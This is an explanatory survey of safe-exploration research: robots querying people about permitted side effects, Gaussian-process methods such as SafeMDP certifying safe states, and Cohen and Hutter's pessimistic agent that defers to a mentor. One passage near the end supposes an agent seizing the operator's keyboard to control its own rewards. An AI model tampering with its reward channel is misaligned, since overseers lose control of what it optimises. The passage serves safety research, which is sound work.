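A person who agrees to answer questions may also want to know how many there will be. Zilberstein, Anagnostides and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation*, point out that minimax-regret elicitation bounds the regret once the questions are over but doesn't limit their number beforehand. Their own method, which asks people to compare pairs of outcomes and learns how much weight each person gives to each objective, does limit the expected number. In simulations with six objectives, it needed fewer questions than minimax regret, while randomly chosen questions failed to reach the target accuracy within 250. The comparison is a little unfair to minimax regret, because Zilberstein and colleagues had to adapt it to recover the weights. It was designed to find a good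 decision, which can take less information. *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) also seeks a guaranteed upper limit on the number of questions, for reward functions that may be neural networks.

### Permission to change things

The same idea applies to side effects, which are changes a robot makes to its surroundings on the way to its goal. A person who asks a robot to turn off a switch may not think to mention that it shouldn't dirty the carpet. *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes the world by a list of features, such as the position of each box and whether each door is open. The robot knows that it may change some features and that others are locked. It treats the rest, the unknown features, as locked until the person says it may change them.

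The robot uses linear programming to find the best plan that avoids every state in which a locked or unknown feature differs from its starting value. If such a plan exists, the robot can carry it out safely without asking anything. But the plan may be a long detour, and the robot can shorten it only by asking.

Asking the person about every feature would be tedious, so the robot first works out which ones could matter. It finds the dominating policies, which are the plans that would be best under some possible set of permissions. A feature is relevant only if at least one dominating policy changes it.

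In Zhang and colleagues' example, the robot has to reach a switch in another room of a building with a carpet, three boxes and three doors. The quickest route crosses the carpet. If the carpet is locked, the next best plan is to move box 1 and open door 2, and after that to move box 2 and open door 2. The slowest of the four plans is to walk around the boxes and open only door 2. No set of permissions would make it worthwhile to move box 3 or open door 3, so the robot never needs to ask about them.

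To find these plans, the robot starts by assuming it is allowed to change every unknown feature, and records which ones its best plan changes. It then locks different combinations of the recorded features and plans again, adding any new features to the record, until it has tried every combination. It can skip a combination if an earlier plan already leaves the extra locked features unchanged, because that plan is still the best available. In the example, the four relevant features have 16 combinations, and the robot skips 11 of them. Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure finds every dominating policy.

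### Three unknown features and one question

A smaller example shows why some ambiguities can remain unresolved at no cost. A robot delivers parcels across an office. It doesn't know whether it may dirty a rug, move a crate or open a window, so it treats all three as locked. It has these plans:

| Plan | Feature changed | Minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Walk down the corridor | None | 10 |
| Cross the rug | Rug | 6 |
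| Move the crate and go behind it | Crate | 12 |
| Open the window on the way | Window | 11 |

There are eight possible sets of permissions. The best plan takes 6 minutes in the four that include the rug and 10 minutes in the other four. Permission to move the crate or open the window never changes the best plan, because walking down the corridor is faster than either and needs no permission.

The robot therefore needs to ask only about the rug. If the answer is yes, it saves four minutes on every delivery. If the answer is no, it keeps using the corridor, which it now knows is the best plan available. Either way, its regret will be zero on every delivery, even if it never resolves the ambiguities about the crate and the window.

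This holds only while the options stay the same. If the person forbids crossing the rug and builders later close the corridor, the window and the crate both become relevant. A guarantee of low regret for one set of plans doesn't generally carry over to another. Zilberstein and colleagues therefore ask about hypothetical outcomes, including ones that no current policy could produce, so that the answers remain useful when the available policies change. This takes more questions. In their study of heart transplant allocation, 26 people answered between 17 and 74 questions each, with an average of 39.8. People who dropped out did so after an average of 8.3 questions. Those questions may be worth asking if an agent will face many different tasks, but the delivery robot needs only one.

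### Which features to ask about

When many features are relevant, the robot may not be able to ask about all of them. Zhang and colleagues let it interrupt the person once, with a query about k features. Let C be the set of features that the person would allow the robot to change, and u(Q, C) the value of the robot's best safe plan after it asks about the features in Q. The maximum regret of a query is

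MR(Q) = max over Q′ and C of [u(Q′, C) − u(Q, C)]

where Q′ is any other query about k features. The robot asks the query with the smallest maximum regret. In the office, if k is 1 and each minute costs 1, asking about the rug has a maximum regret of 0, while asking about the crate or the window has a maximum regret of 4.

This design avoids the problem from the first section, where a worst-case planner with a safe default would not sacrifice anything to get information. The robot plans for the worst case when it acts, in that it never changes a feature without permission. But it chooses its questions by regret, which accounts for what it could gain with permission. It also doesn't weigh that gain against the burden of interrupting the human, because the designer has already allowed it one query.

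Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a simulated robot in a 6 × 6 grid. They placed ten carpets at random but kept them out of the left column and top row, so there was always a safe route. Crossing a carpet carried no penalty and crossing any other cell carried a penalty of up to 1, so the robot could reduce its total penalty if it had permission to cross carpets. Over 1,500 trials, their algorithm always found a query with the smallest possible maximum regret and used much less computation than an exhaustive search.

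They also compared it with a heuristic called Chain of Adversaries, which builds a query by repeatedly adding the features of whichever plan would reduce maximum regret the most. The heuristic did nearly as well when k was small but fell behind as k grew, with the largest gap when the robot could ask about four of ten relevant features. Once the robot could ask about nearly every feature, even random queries worked well. The trials measured query quality without involving people, so they don't show whether a person would find the questions easy to answer.

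In larger problems, the robot may have to choose its queries approximately. This can make its questions less useful, but its actions are no less safe if it still computes its final plan under all the restrictions. Zhang and colleagues also consider more detailed permissions, such as letting a robot open a door as long as it closes the door again before finishing.

### Looking for any safe plan

The delivery robot can always take the corridor, but in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints* (2020), Zhang, Durfee and Singh consider a robot that starts with no known safe way to reach its goal. It could avoid side effects by standing still, but they don't count that as a solution, because a robot that never does its task also surprises its user. The robot asks about one feature at a time until it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists, in which case it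 stops and tells the person.

An example with two routes and four unknown features illustrates the problem. The upper route changes features 1 and 2, and the lower route changes features 1 and 3. Neither changes feature 4, so asking about it can't help the robot find a safe route or rule one out. Suppose the robot is allowed to change feature 1 with probability 0.5, and features 2 and 3 with probability 0.6 each. A natural approach is to pick the route most likely to be safe and ask first about the feature on it that the robot is most likely to be allowed to change. This takes 2.24 questions on average. Starting with feature 1 takes only 1.7, because half the time the answer is no, which rules out both routes.

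Zhang and colleagues score each question by its expected progress towards both possible conclusions. To prove that no safe plan exists, the robot needs to find a locked feature on every route. To show that a safe plan does exist, it needs to find a free feature in every blocking set, meaning a minimal group of features that would close off all the routes if they were all locked. Here the blocking sets are feature 1 alone, and features 2 and 3 together. The score is

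score(f) = P(f free) × share of blocking sets containing f + P(f locked) × share of routes that change f

Feature 1 scores 0.5 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75 and features 2 and 3 score 0.5 each, so the robot asks about feature 1 first. The shares are calculated over the blocking sets and routes that the answers so far haven't resolved.

The score can mislead when one conclusion is much more likely than the other. If the probability of permission is 0.9 for feature 1 and 0.1 for the other two, the robot still starts with feature 1 and asks 2.71 questions on average. There is probably no safe plan, and the quickest way to prove it is usually to ask about features 2 and 3. A more elaborate score accounts for how likely each conclusion is and estimates how many questions would remain after each answer. With this score, the robot starts with feature 2 and asks 2.09 questions on average.

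In simulated rooms with 10 to 14 carpets and 200 trials for each setting, choosing questions by either score required close to the smallest possible number of questions. The more elaborate score needed slightly fewer questions but slightly more computation. Finding the exact optimum took about 41 seconds per question with 14 carpets and was impractical in a larger room with 40.

The probabilities affect only the order of the questions. Even if the person is 99.9% likely to allow the robot to cross a carpet, it won't cross until they agree. The robot therefore stays cautious about a relevant feature until the person answers, however strong the other evidence is.

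### What the methods assume

These methods all rely on the person answering correctly. If someone mistakenly says that a box is safe to move, the robot treats it as movable and has no reason to ask again. A wrong answer to a bound query can likewise rule out the true reward permanently. Real answers are also noisier than simulated ones. When Zilberstein and colleagues gave each participant ten further comparisons, the weights they had learned predicted 75.8% of the answers. This rose to 93.6% when they excluded answers of "too close to call" and allowed a margin for near-ties. Some of the remaining errors may come from the model's assumption that people add up their objectives with fixed weights.

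The list of features is a bigger problem, because the robot can lock only the features on it. If the list covers carpets, boxes and doors but not the cat, the robot may get permission to leave a door open, which could let the cat out. Zhang and colleagues also assume that the robot and the person understand the features in the same way, so the questions have to make sense to the person.

Several researchers have tried to relax this assumption. Boutilier (2009) extended minimax-regret elicitation to features that users define for themselves. The system learns what a feature means and how much the user values it at the same time. *High-dimensional Regret Minimization* (2025) finds the attributes that matter to a user without anyone selecting them first, and lets the user skip questions or stop early. This helps when the list of attributes is too long, but not when it leaves something out. *Asking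 Smarter Questions* (2026) addresses how people respond to the features they see. Before each comparison, the robot decides which features the person should attend to, and it interprets the answer accordingly.

*Avoiding Negative Side Effects* (2022) addresses agents that are unaware of their side effects. It proposes learning from user feedback and altering the environment so that the agent does less damage. Anand and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback*, develop the feedback approach. Their robot starts by assuming that all its actions are safe, which is the opposite of the default for Zhang and colleagues' robot. It groups similar states together, asks about a few in each group, then asks more in the groups where the answers contradicted its predictions. A classifier extends what it learns to states it hasn't asked about. The robot doesn't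 need a list of forbidden changes, but it still needs features that distinguish harmful states from harmless ones, such as whether the ground is grass and whether there is a puddle.

Anand and Saisubramanian's robot also chooses how to ask. It can request approval of an action, a demonstration or a correction, or track where the person is looking, and it weighs how much it has learned from each format against the effort required of the person. In a simulated city where some side effects were unavoidable, the average cost of reaching the goal was 36.1 for a robot that ignored side effects, 49.2 for Anand and Saisubramanian's robot, and 51.4 for one that knew all the penalties in advance. The extra cost came mostly from avoiding damage.

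This robot stops asking when its budget of questions runs out, whether or not it has learned enough. Unlike Zhang and colleagues' agent, it therefore isn't guaranteed to change only what the person has allowed. Anand and Saisubramanian still assume that any feedback the robot receives is immediate and accurate, and they simulated the feedback for most of their tests.

In correction, their most efficient format, the robot doesn't ask before acting. It carries out its plan while a person watches and steps in when it is about to do something unacceptable. That may be fine for a robot walking on grass, but if a robot is about to break a vase, a person who reacts a moment too late can't undo the damage. Correction also requires constant supervision, whereas the delivery robot's user has to answer only one question about the rug.

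Sometimes nobody is available to answer. *Conservative Agency* (2019) limits side effects without asking questions, by having the agent preserve its ability to pursue other reward functions, even randomly generated ones. Zhang and colleagues' robots have no such fallback, so without an answer, the robot with a safe detour keeps taking it and the robot with no safe plan never sets off.

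## Exploring outward from a known safe start

An agent may still be able to learn by itself when nobody is available to answer its questions. A rover on safe ground can measure the slope beneath it, work out that the next metre can't be much steeper, then move forward and measure again. It can do this because its designer has told it that nearby places are similarly safe. The walker on the known path couldn't learn this way, because both of its hypotheses predicted the same experience there.

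*Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduces SafeOpt, an algorithm built on this assumption. SafeOpt tries one setting after another in search of the best, and every setting it tries must score above a safety threshold h. One of the paper's applications is electrical stimulation of the spinal cord after an injury, where a bad setting can be painful. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2016) extends SafeOpt to agents whose options depend on where they are. In the extended algorithm, SafeMDP, r(s) measures how safe state s is, and the agent's task is to find every state it can safely visit. Because the designer has made exploration the goal, the agent never has to decide whether information is worth a sacrifice, the decision that left the worst-case planner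 stuck.

### From one reading to the next cell

Both algorithms represent what the agent knows with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. The designer supplies a kernel, a formula for how closely the values at two states are related, which usually makes nearby states more closely related. Suppose the agent starts with an estimate of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 for every cell, and the kernel gives neighbouring cells a correlation of 0.8. An exact reading of 0.6 in one cell moves the estimate for the next cell to 0.48 and cuts its standard deviation to 0.6.

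From the estimate μ and the standard deviation σ, the agent computes a confidence interval for each state:

μ(s) ± √β σ(s)

A larger β makes the interval wider and the agent more cautious. The agent keeps only the values that every interval so far has contained. The lowest of these is the lower bound l(s), and the highest is the upper bound u(s).

The designer also supplies a number L, the Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast safety can change with distance. If two states are a distance d apart, their safety differs by at most L × d. The agent can therefore certify a state s without visiting it if some state s′ in its safe set satisfies

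l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h

Take a line of cells with a threshold of 0 and an L of 0.2 per cell. The agent starts on cell 0, which its designer has declared safe, and moves outward.

| Cell measured | Lower bound | Lowest possible values in the cells beyond | Newly certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.4, 0.2, 0, −0.2 | Cells 1 to 3 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.1, −0.1 | Cell 4 |
| 4 | 0.1 | −0.1 | None |

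The agent still considers cell 4 worth measuring after one reading, since further readings could raise its lower bound. It looks for expanders, which are safe states that would certify a new state if their true value equaled their upper bound. SafeMDP repeatedly travels to the most uncertain expander and measures it. Suppose this narrows the value of cell 4 to between 0.1 and 0.15. Even 0.15 is too low to certify cell 5, so cell 4 is no longer an expander. The earlier cells can't certify cell 5 either. If cell 4 is worth at most 0.15, then cell 3 is worth at most 0.35 and cell 2 at most 0.55, and each is also 0.05 too low.

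The agent then stops, although cell 5 could still be worth anything from −0.1 to 0.35. If there is a second safe region at cell 8, the agent never reaches it, even if cells 5, 6 and 7 are also safe. Every reading the agent can safely take is consistent with some safety functions that make cell 5 dangerous and others that make it harmless. Careful trials have moved the start of the ambiguity from cell 1 to cell 5 but have not eliminated it.

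### The guarantee

An agent on a line can usually turn round, but on real terrain it may slide into a hole it can't get out of. SafeMDP therefore enters a certified state only if it can reach the state from its present safe set and return through other certified states. If the step from cell 3 to cell 4 were a drop that the agent couldn't climb, and no other safe route led back, it would stay out of cell 4 even if the cell itself were safe. This requires the agent to know in advance where each of its actions leads, so it is uncertain only about whether the destination is safe.

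Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never visits an unsafe state and finds the whole safely reachable set, to within a tolerance ε, after a finite number of readings. This set contains every state that an agent could certify by repeating the steps above, with a safe way back each time. Because readings are noisy, the agent can learn a value only to within ε, so the guarantee covers only states it could still certify after subtracting ε from each true value. On the line of cells, a tolerance of 0.2 would remove cell 4 from the guarantee, because cell 3 would need to be worth 0.4 but is worth at most 0.35.

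The agent also uses the tolerance to decide when to stop exploring. It stops once the interval for every expander is no wider than ε. By then it has determined which states it may enter, and it treats all the others as dangerous without having determined whether they are.

The safety half of the proof requires very wide intervals. Turchetta and colleagues set

β = 2B + 300 γ log³(t/δ)

where B limits how irregular the safety function can be, γ is the most that t readings could reveal about it, and δ is the permitted probability of failure. With 100 readings, a δ of 5% and a γ of only 1, β is above 130,000, so each interval extends more than 360 standard deviations in both directions. An agent with intervals that wide would need an enormous number of readings before it took its first step.

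### A rover on Martian terrain

Turchetta and colleagues tested SafeMDP on a digital model of a 120 by 70 metre area of Mars, divided into one-metre cells. Their rover can climb slopes of up to 30°, and a steeper climb could damage it. They set the safe limit at 25°, so each one-metre step may rise by at most 47 centimetres. The rover doesn't know the heights in advance. It starts on fairly flat ground, with a hill it can't climb in one corner and a crater it couldn't leave in another.

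In 525 iterations, SafeMDP explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach, without trying to enter the crater or climb the hill. Turchetta and colleagues compared it with four simpler methods:

- A rover that respected the slope limit but ignored the need for a way back soon reached a place with no safe route to its next target.
- A rover that ignored the slope limit crossed the edge of the crater and eventually attempted an unsafe move.
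- A rover that moved at random also attempted an unsafe move, after exploring a little.
- A rover that measured the most uncertain safe place, whether or not it was an expander, stayed safe but covered only a small part of the area.

The last comparison is the most informative about how an agent can stop being cautious. That rover was as careful as SafeMDP and took as many readings, but it took them where the results couldn't enlarge the safe set.

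However, the rover did not run under the theorem's conditions. Turchetta and colleagues fixed β at 2, which by their formula gives intervals of about 1.4 standard deviations each way. If the model is right, the true value at any one place is below such an interval about 8% of the time. Most of those places would still be above the threshold, but this is far from a guarantee for the whole journey. The researchers also had to tune the kernel to get both safety and good exploration. A designer can do this on a digital map, where a failed run destroys nothing, but must then hope that the next site is similar.

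### What the designer has to supply

L enters the safety proof in a single line:

h ≤ l(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≤ r(s′) − L × d(s, s′) ≤ r(s)

The last step holds only if L is at least as large as the real limit. Suppose safety can change by 0.5 per cell, but the designer has entered 0.2. The lower bound of 0.6 at cell 0 still certifies cells 1 to 3, although cell 2 could now be worth −0.4. On the way there, the agent might measure 0.1 at cell 1. A fall from 0.6 to 0.1 in one step is impossible if L is 0.2, so a person would suspect that something was wrong. SafeMDP would continue to cell 2 anyway, because it needs only one safe cell whose bound extends that far, which cell 0 still provides, and no step of the algorithm revises L.

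If L is too large, the agent is safe but may learn nothing. With an L of 0.7, the same bound of 0.6 doesn't certify cell 1, and the agent stays on cell 0 forever. A designer who wants to guarantee safety will choose a high value, but as *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out, the worst-case constant is typically so large that the safe set can't expand.

Researchers have found several ways to avoid choosing L directly. In one set of tests, Sui and colleagues estimated it from the slopes of random functions drawn from their Gaussian process. *Adaptive and Safe Bayesian Optimization in High Dimensions via One-Dimensional Subspaces* (2019) notes that a designer can derive L from a limit on the function's irregularity, like B in the formula above. Sui and colleagues also suggest certifying a state whenever its own confidence interval lies above the threshold, which makes L unnecessary.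 *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses a version without L to adjust the controls of small helicopters, and according to *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), some popular variants of SafeOpt also omit L. In the Mars experiment, SafeMDP used L only to identify expanders.

Without L, the agent has to rely on the kernel to generalise from one cell to its neighbours. In the earlier example, a correlation of 0.8 between neighbours gave the next cell an estimate of 0.48 and a standard deviation of 0.6. With intervals of two standard deviations, its lower bound is −0.72, so the agent stays away. If the designer had set the correlation to 0.99, the same reading would give an estimate of 0.59, a standard deviation of 0.14 and a lower bound of about 0.31, and the agent would go in. The decision changes only because the designer assumed that neighbouring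 cells are more similar.

The starting set also comes from outside the agent. Sui and colleagues call the problem hopeless without any assumptions, since the agent wouldn't know where to begin. SafeMDP sets the lower bound of every starting state to the threshold before it takes a reading, so it cannot detect that its designer wrongly labeled one of them safe.

More outside input can also restart an agent that has stopped. If someone vouches for cell 5, the agent can go there and measure it, and a lower bound of 0.2 would certify cell 6. SafeOpt could restart if someone vouched only for cell 8, because it can try any setting at any time. SafeMDP would also need a safe route there and back.

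### Exploring only where it pays

SafeMDP maps everything it can reach, whether or not the result is useful. If a robot's most valuable job is in cell 2, its readings in cells 3 and 4 are wasted. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) avoids this by adding an algorithm called GoOSE to an ordinary learning algorithm that ignores safety. The ordinary algorithm proposes a target from the states that could still turn out to be safe. If GoOSE has already certified the target, the agent goes there. Otherwise GoOSE takes readings only where they help determine whether the target is safe, much as the delivery robot asked only about the rug.

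Suppose the ordinary algorithm proposes cell 8. At first, the upper bounds are high enough that cell 8 could still be certified. Once the readings show that cell 4 is worth at most 0.15, GoOSE can rule out certifying cell 8 to the required accuracy. It then removes cell 8 from the list, without having determined whether it is safe, and requests another target.

GoOSE also expands its safe set faster. SafeMDP adds only states within one step of its current safe set. After the first reading on the line, it therefore adds cells 1, 2 and 3 in separate rounds, while GoOSE adds all three at once. In experiments on both choosing settings and moving between states, Turchetta and colleagues found that GoOSE needed significantly less data than earlier methods.

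Later work applies the same ideas to machines that move continuously. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) still requires a safe return and proves that exploration finishes in finite time. It uses a known L to concentrate readings near the edge of the safe set, and its guarantee depends on L being correct.

### Crossing to a separate safe region

None of these methods would take the agent from cell 4 to cell 8. *GoSafe* (Baumann, Marco and colleagues, 2021) addresses a related case in which a robot chooses settings for its own controller. The robot can switch from setting 4 to setting 8 without trying the ones between, and it can watch what happens while setting 8 is running and intervene. SafeOpt doesn't use the ability to watch and intervene during a trial, because it treats each trial as a single event that is either safe or not.

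GoSafe works in three stages. The robot first explores settings from its normal starting position, as SafeOpt does. It then varies the starting position as well, to learn which positions it can recover from and which setting to use as a backup in each. Once it can't expand its safe set any further, it tries settings from anywhere in the range, starting from positions it knows to be safe. If the robot's motion reaches the border of the positions it can recover from, it switches to the backup. If the new setting runs without triggering the backup, the robot has found a new safe region and returns to the first stage to explore it.

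Baumann and colleagues prove that, under suitable assumptions, the robot finds the best safe setting overall while avoiding failures with high probability. They demonstrate the method on a Furuta pendulum, a laboratory device in which a motor turns a horizontal arm to balance a pendulum attached to its end.

The second stage must come before the third, because otherwise the robot would know so few recoverable positions that it would have to interrupt most of its trials. The method also relies on the system passing through recoverable positions before it fails, as a pendulum does before it falls, so that the backup has time to act. If a trial's first action is irreversible, the backup can't help, and the robot is back to waiting at the edge of its safe set.

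### A classifier that extends its own labels

The forum post *Implications of automated ontology identification* applies a similar expansion to concepts. It describes a program that answers a yes-or-no question, such as whether a diamond is still in a vault, by reading the internal calculations of an AI system that predicts what the vault's cameras will show. People can label only an easy set of cases. The program must never wrongly answer yes, though it may wrongly answer no. It must also answer yes in at least one case outside the easy set.

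If a program met both conditions, its new yes answers would certainly be correct, so its designers could add them to the easy set, train another program on the larger set, and repeat. If another extension is always possible, the process can stop only when the classifier gets every answer right.

The post argues that this is implausible, because people adjust their concepts to suit their purposes when they meet something new. At a paragliding event, the organisers distinguished licensed pilots from unlicensed ones. Then a very experienced pilot arrived from another country without the local licence. The organisers could have extended the distinction in several reasonable ways, and they chose the one that suited their purpose. Labels for factual questions don't include such purposes, so the post questions where the perfect classifier could have learned them. It gives this as a reason to doubt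 that the original program could exist, but acknowledges that it has no formal proof.

Several commenters object that relabelling can't create information. In the line of cells, for example, the reading at cell 0 implies that cell 3 is worth at least 0. If the agent recorded that lower bound as a measurement, it still couldn't certify anything beyond cell 3. SafeMDP gets further only because it goes to cell 3 and takes a new reading. The authors agree that no procedure can learn more than the evidence supports, but they reply that nobody knows how much the easy labels support, and that the repeated extensions might just be steps in working it out.

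Another commenter points out that a program can make endless progress and still never learn to handle some cases. In a second example from the post, a program decides whether Hungarian essays are about astrology, and the easy set might contain only essays below a certain length. The program could learn to ignore one blank space at the end of an essay, then two, then three. Each step correctly handles new cases, but the program never learns to judge an essay with more words. The authors accept this and suggest requiring each step to solve a certain share of the remaining cases. SafeMDP avoids the problem because its set of states is finite.

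The requirement of perfect safety also drew criticism. One commenter considers a machine with 20 on-off switches, where half of the 2²⁰ states are safe, and a program that makes a mistake once in every 1,024 extensions. The program's chance of labeling all the safe states without an error is about 1 in 10²²³. The authors concede that they probably need a weaker guarantee. Another commenter argues that the paradox arises only because the program gives its own guesses as much weight as the original labels, and that the paradox would disappear if the program's confidence fell with distance from those labels. SafeMDP does something like this when it subtracts L × d.

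Commenters mainly disagree about whether the program could determine when to stop. One thinks that for any set of labels there is a larger set of cases that definitely don't go too far, and that a program could identify this larger set without understanding much about human values. This would correspond to the agent halting at cell 4. Another suggests having the program output "ambiguous" when appropriate and choosing plans that keep the diamond in an unambiguous state.

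The reply to the first of these commenters describes a surgical robot that turns a pet dog into its mirror image, down to the molecules. The dog seems healthy, but it can't digest any food on Earth and starves. A mirror-image diamond, however, is as good as the original. Moving or rotating either one is harmless, but a program would have to treat mirroring as a small change for a diamond and a large one for a dog. The commenter accepts that some cases have no clear answer but still expects there to be a set of safe extensions that contains at least the logical consequences of the labels.

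This difficulty doesn't arise in SafeMDP, because the designer supplies the distance d along with L. Agents that ask for help when a situation is too far from familiar ones also need a measure of distance. For a rover, the designer can use metres. But by most geometric measures a dog is very close to its mirror image, and a designer who didn't know about mirror-image molecules would have no reason to choose a measure that put the two dogs far apart.

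## A pessimistic learner that can hand control to a mentor

Michael K. Cohen (michaelcohen) and Marcus Hutter designed a pessimistic agent in 2020 that doesn't need a measure of distance. It starts with a very large set of world-models, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that will follow any sequence of actions. Some of these models predict that life will go on as usual until a certain event happens, after which all rewards will stop forever. The agent plans for the worst of the models it still takes seriously, so it won't cause the event itself. It leaves exploration to its mentor, which can be a trusted program instead of a human.

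### How many world-models to take seriously

The agent ranks its world-models by posterior probability and keeps the most probable ones until their total exceeds β, a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. It then picks the plan with the highest worst-case value among the models it has kept:

max over π of min over kept models ν of V(π, ν)

V(π, ν) is the expected reward from following plan π under world-model ν, with later rewards counting for less. World-models predict rewards as well as observations, so reward ambiguity is one kind of disagreement between them.

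Rewards must lie between 0 and 1 here, so suppose the walker's known path is worth 0.5 a day. Under the safe model, which has a probability of 0.9, the unmarked path is worth 0.8 a day. Under the harmful model, which has a probability of 0.1, it is worth 0.2. If β is 0.85, the safe model's probability already exceeds it, so the agent ignores the harmful model and takes the unmarked path. If β is 0.95, the agent has to keep both models. The unmarked path is then worth 0.2 in the worst case, so the agent stays on the known path.

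As noted in the first section, this cut-off ignores the stakes, so the agent can drop a harmful model no matter how much harm that model predicts. The agent can also be too careful. With a β of 0.95, it would stay on the known path even if the harmful model put the other path at 0.49, giving up a 90% chance of gaining 0.3 a day to avoid a 10% chance of losing 0.01. A designer worried about a catastrophe has to set β to guard against it, and the agent then applies the same β to trivial choices.

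### When the agent asks

At every step, the agent decides as follows whether to act or defer to the mentor:

1. It draws one world-model at random, according to its posterior. It also draws a mentor-model, which is a guess at the policy the mentor follows.
2. It computes X, the value of following that mentor-model in that world-model.
3. It compares X with its own worst-case value, Y, plus a random positive number, Z. If X is greater than Y + Z, it defers to the mentor.
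4. It also defers if Y is zero, which means that every plan is worthless under at least one of the models it has kept.

Suppose Z is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. The walker has a β of 0.95 and thinks the mentor is equally likely to always take the unmarked path or never take it. It draws the safe model together with the adventurous mentor 45% of the time. X is then 0.8, which is 0.3 more than Y, and Z is below 0.3 in 15% of cases. The walker therefore has about a 7% chance of asking on the first day. Every other draw gives an X of 0.5 or less, so it can't lead to a query.

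If the mentor takes the unmarked path and it turns out to be safe, the harmful model is wrong and the agent takes that path on its own from then on. If the mentor stays on the known path, the agent learns that it has the unadventurous mentor. Every later draw then gives an X of 0.5, so the agent never asks again. But the harmful model keeps its probability of 0.1, because the agent updates its world-models only on what follows each action, not on which action the mentor chose, and so the agent stays on the known path forever.

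### The three results

Cohen and Hutter assume that the agent's set of world-models includes the true one, that its set of mentor-models includes the mentor's real policy, and that real rewards never fall below some positive minimum. They don't assume that the agent can undo its mistakes or that it will ever see the same situation twice.

Under these assumptions, the agent's policy does at least as well as the mentor's in the limit. The comparison starts from the agent's current position, so if the agent has already made an irreversible mistake, the benchmark is what the mentor could achieve after that mistake.

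The probability of querying the mentor also tends to zero. The theorem is weaker than Rohin Shah's claim in his forum summary that the agent queries only finitely many times. A query probability of 1/t on day t tends to zero but can still produce infinitely many queries.

The safety result concerns unprecedented events. An event E is any condition on the agent's history up to and including its latest action. One of Cohen's examples is that everyone is probably about to be dead. The probability that the agent will ever be the first to cause E is at most

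(1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the prior probability of the true world-model and c is a positive constant that depends on E. As β approaches 1, this bound approaches zero. The designers don't have to describe E, but they do have to include world-models with enough computing time and memory to recognise it. An action that will probably lead to disaster a year later also counts as an event, but recognising it may take more computation than recognising the disaster.

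### A model that caution never refutes

To prove the safety result, Cohen and Hutter consider a "ruin model", which makes the same predictions as the true model until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. As long as E hasn't happened, every observation multiplies the weights of the two models by the same factor, just as each day on the known path did for the walker's two hypotheses. The ratio between them therefore never changes:

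P(ruin model | D) = c × P(true model | D)

If c is 0.01, the probabilities might develop like this:

| Stage | True model | Ruin model | All other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1% | 0.01% | 98.99% |
| Some evidence | 50% | 0.5% | 49.5% |
| Much more evidence | 95% | 0.95% | 4.05% |

Evidence about ordinary life makes the ruin model more probable, because it eliminates rival models that predicted ordinary life badly. Suppose β is 0.992. The models the agent leaves out then have a total probability of less than 0.8%, so by the last stage the models it keeps must include the ruin model. Any plan that begins by causing E is worth zero in the worst case. If another plan has a positive worst-case value, the agent prefers it. If none does, Y is zero and the mentor chooses the action.

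At the start, however, the ruin model has a probability of only 0.01%, and the agent may leave it out. To limit the lifetime risk to 1% in this example, the designer would need a β of 0.999999. Cohen and Hutter suggest letting the mentor take all the actions for a while. If that raises the probability of the true model to 50% before the agent first acts, a β of 0.99995 is enough.

An unlucky run of observations could still make the true model, and the ruin model with it, look so improbable that the agent drops both. Doob's martingale inequality limits this risk. For example, the chance that the true model's probability ever falls to a tenth of its starting value is at most one in ten.

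The constant c is smaller for events that are harder to describe. If the designers halve a model's prior probability for every extra bit in its program, an event that takes 20 bits to specify has a c of about one in a million, and β has to be correspondingly higher. This weakness also allows the agent to act. Every action is new in some respect, if only because nobody has taken it at that moment, so an agent that refused to cause any new event could do nothing.

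Only the mentor can end the agent's caution about a simple event E. If the mentor causes E and the rewards continue, the ruin model is proved wrong and no longer stops the agent from causing E. So if the mentor takes a deadly risk once and survives, the agent may then take the same risk.

### The end of asking

As the agent gains experience, the models it keeps come to agree about the effects of its usual behaviour, but they may still disagree about actions that neither the agent nor the mentor takes. The agent stops handing control to the mentor because it no longer expects the mentor to do much better than the agent's own worst case. This can happen while an untried action is as ambiguous as ever, and the agent then keeps avoiding the action without resolving the ambiguity.

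Cohen and Hutter give an example in which this is desirable. An operator in Oxford types an agent's rewards on a keyboard. One world-model predicts that the rewards depend on how satisfied the operator is, and another that they depend on which keys are pressed. The two models make the same predictions as long as the operator types honestly. An agent that maximises expected reward might seize the keyboard to find out which model is right. A pessimistic agent that keeps both models would leave it alone, because the first model predicts little reward for seizing it. Cohen thinks this takes a much lower β than the safety theorem does, but he and Hutter present the argument as informal and don't claim to have settled the matter.

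The agent can stay within precedent and still behave differently from its mentor. Suppose heads earns a reward of 1, tails earns 0.5, and the mentor chooses by tossing a fair coin. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent will choose heads more than half the time, whatever the value of β. An observer testing whether the choices come from a fair coin will eventually be 99% certain that they don't, which would probably never happen if the mentor made every choice.

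By the safety theorem, if the agent's world-models can recognise the moment when the observer becomes certain, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not cause that moment itself. The observer becomes certain anyway, so the mentor must cause it, by innocently tossing heads. The theorem therefore doesn't stop the agent from creating a situation in which an ordinary action by the mentor has an unprecedented effect.

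### Why the agent doesn't explore for itself

An agent could do without a mentor if it explored enough to be sure of finding the best policy. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, show why such exploration is dangerous. They consider agents that are guaranteed, in any computable environment, to approach the best performance still available from wherever they are. They prove that, for any given event, such an agent will with probability 1 either cause it or lose the ability to cause it. If the event is the agent's own destruction, it ends up destroyed or incapacitated.

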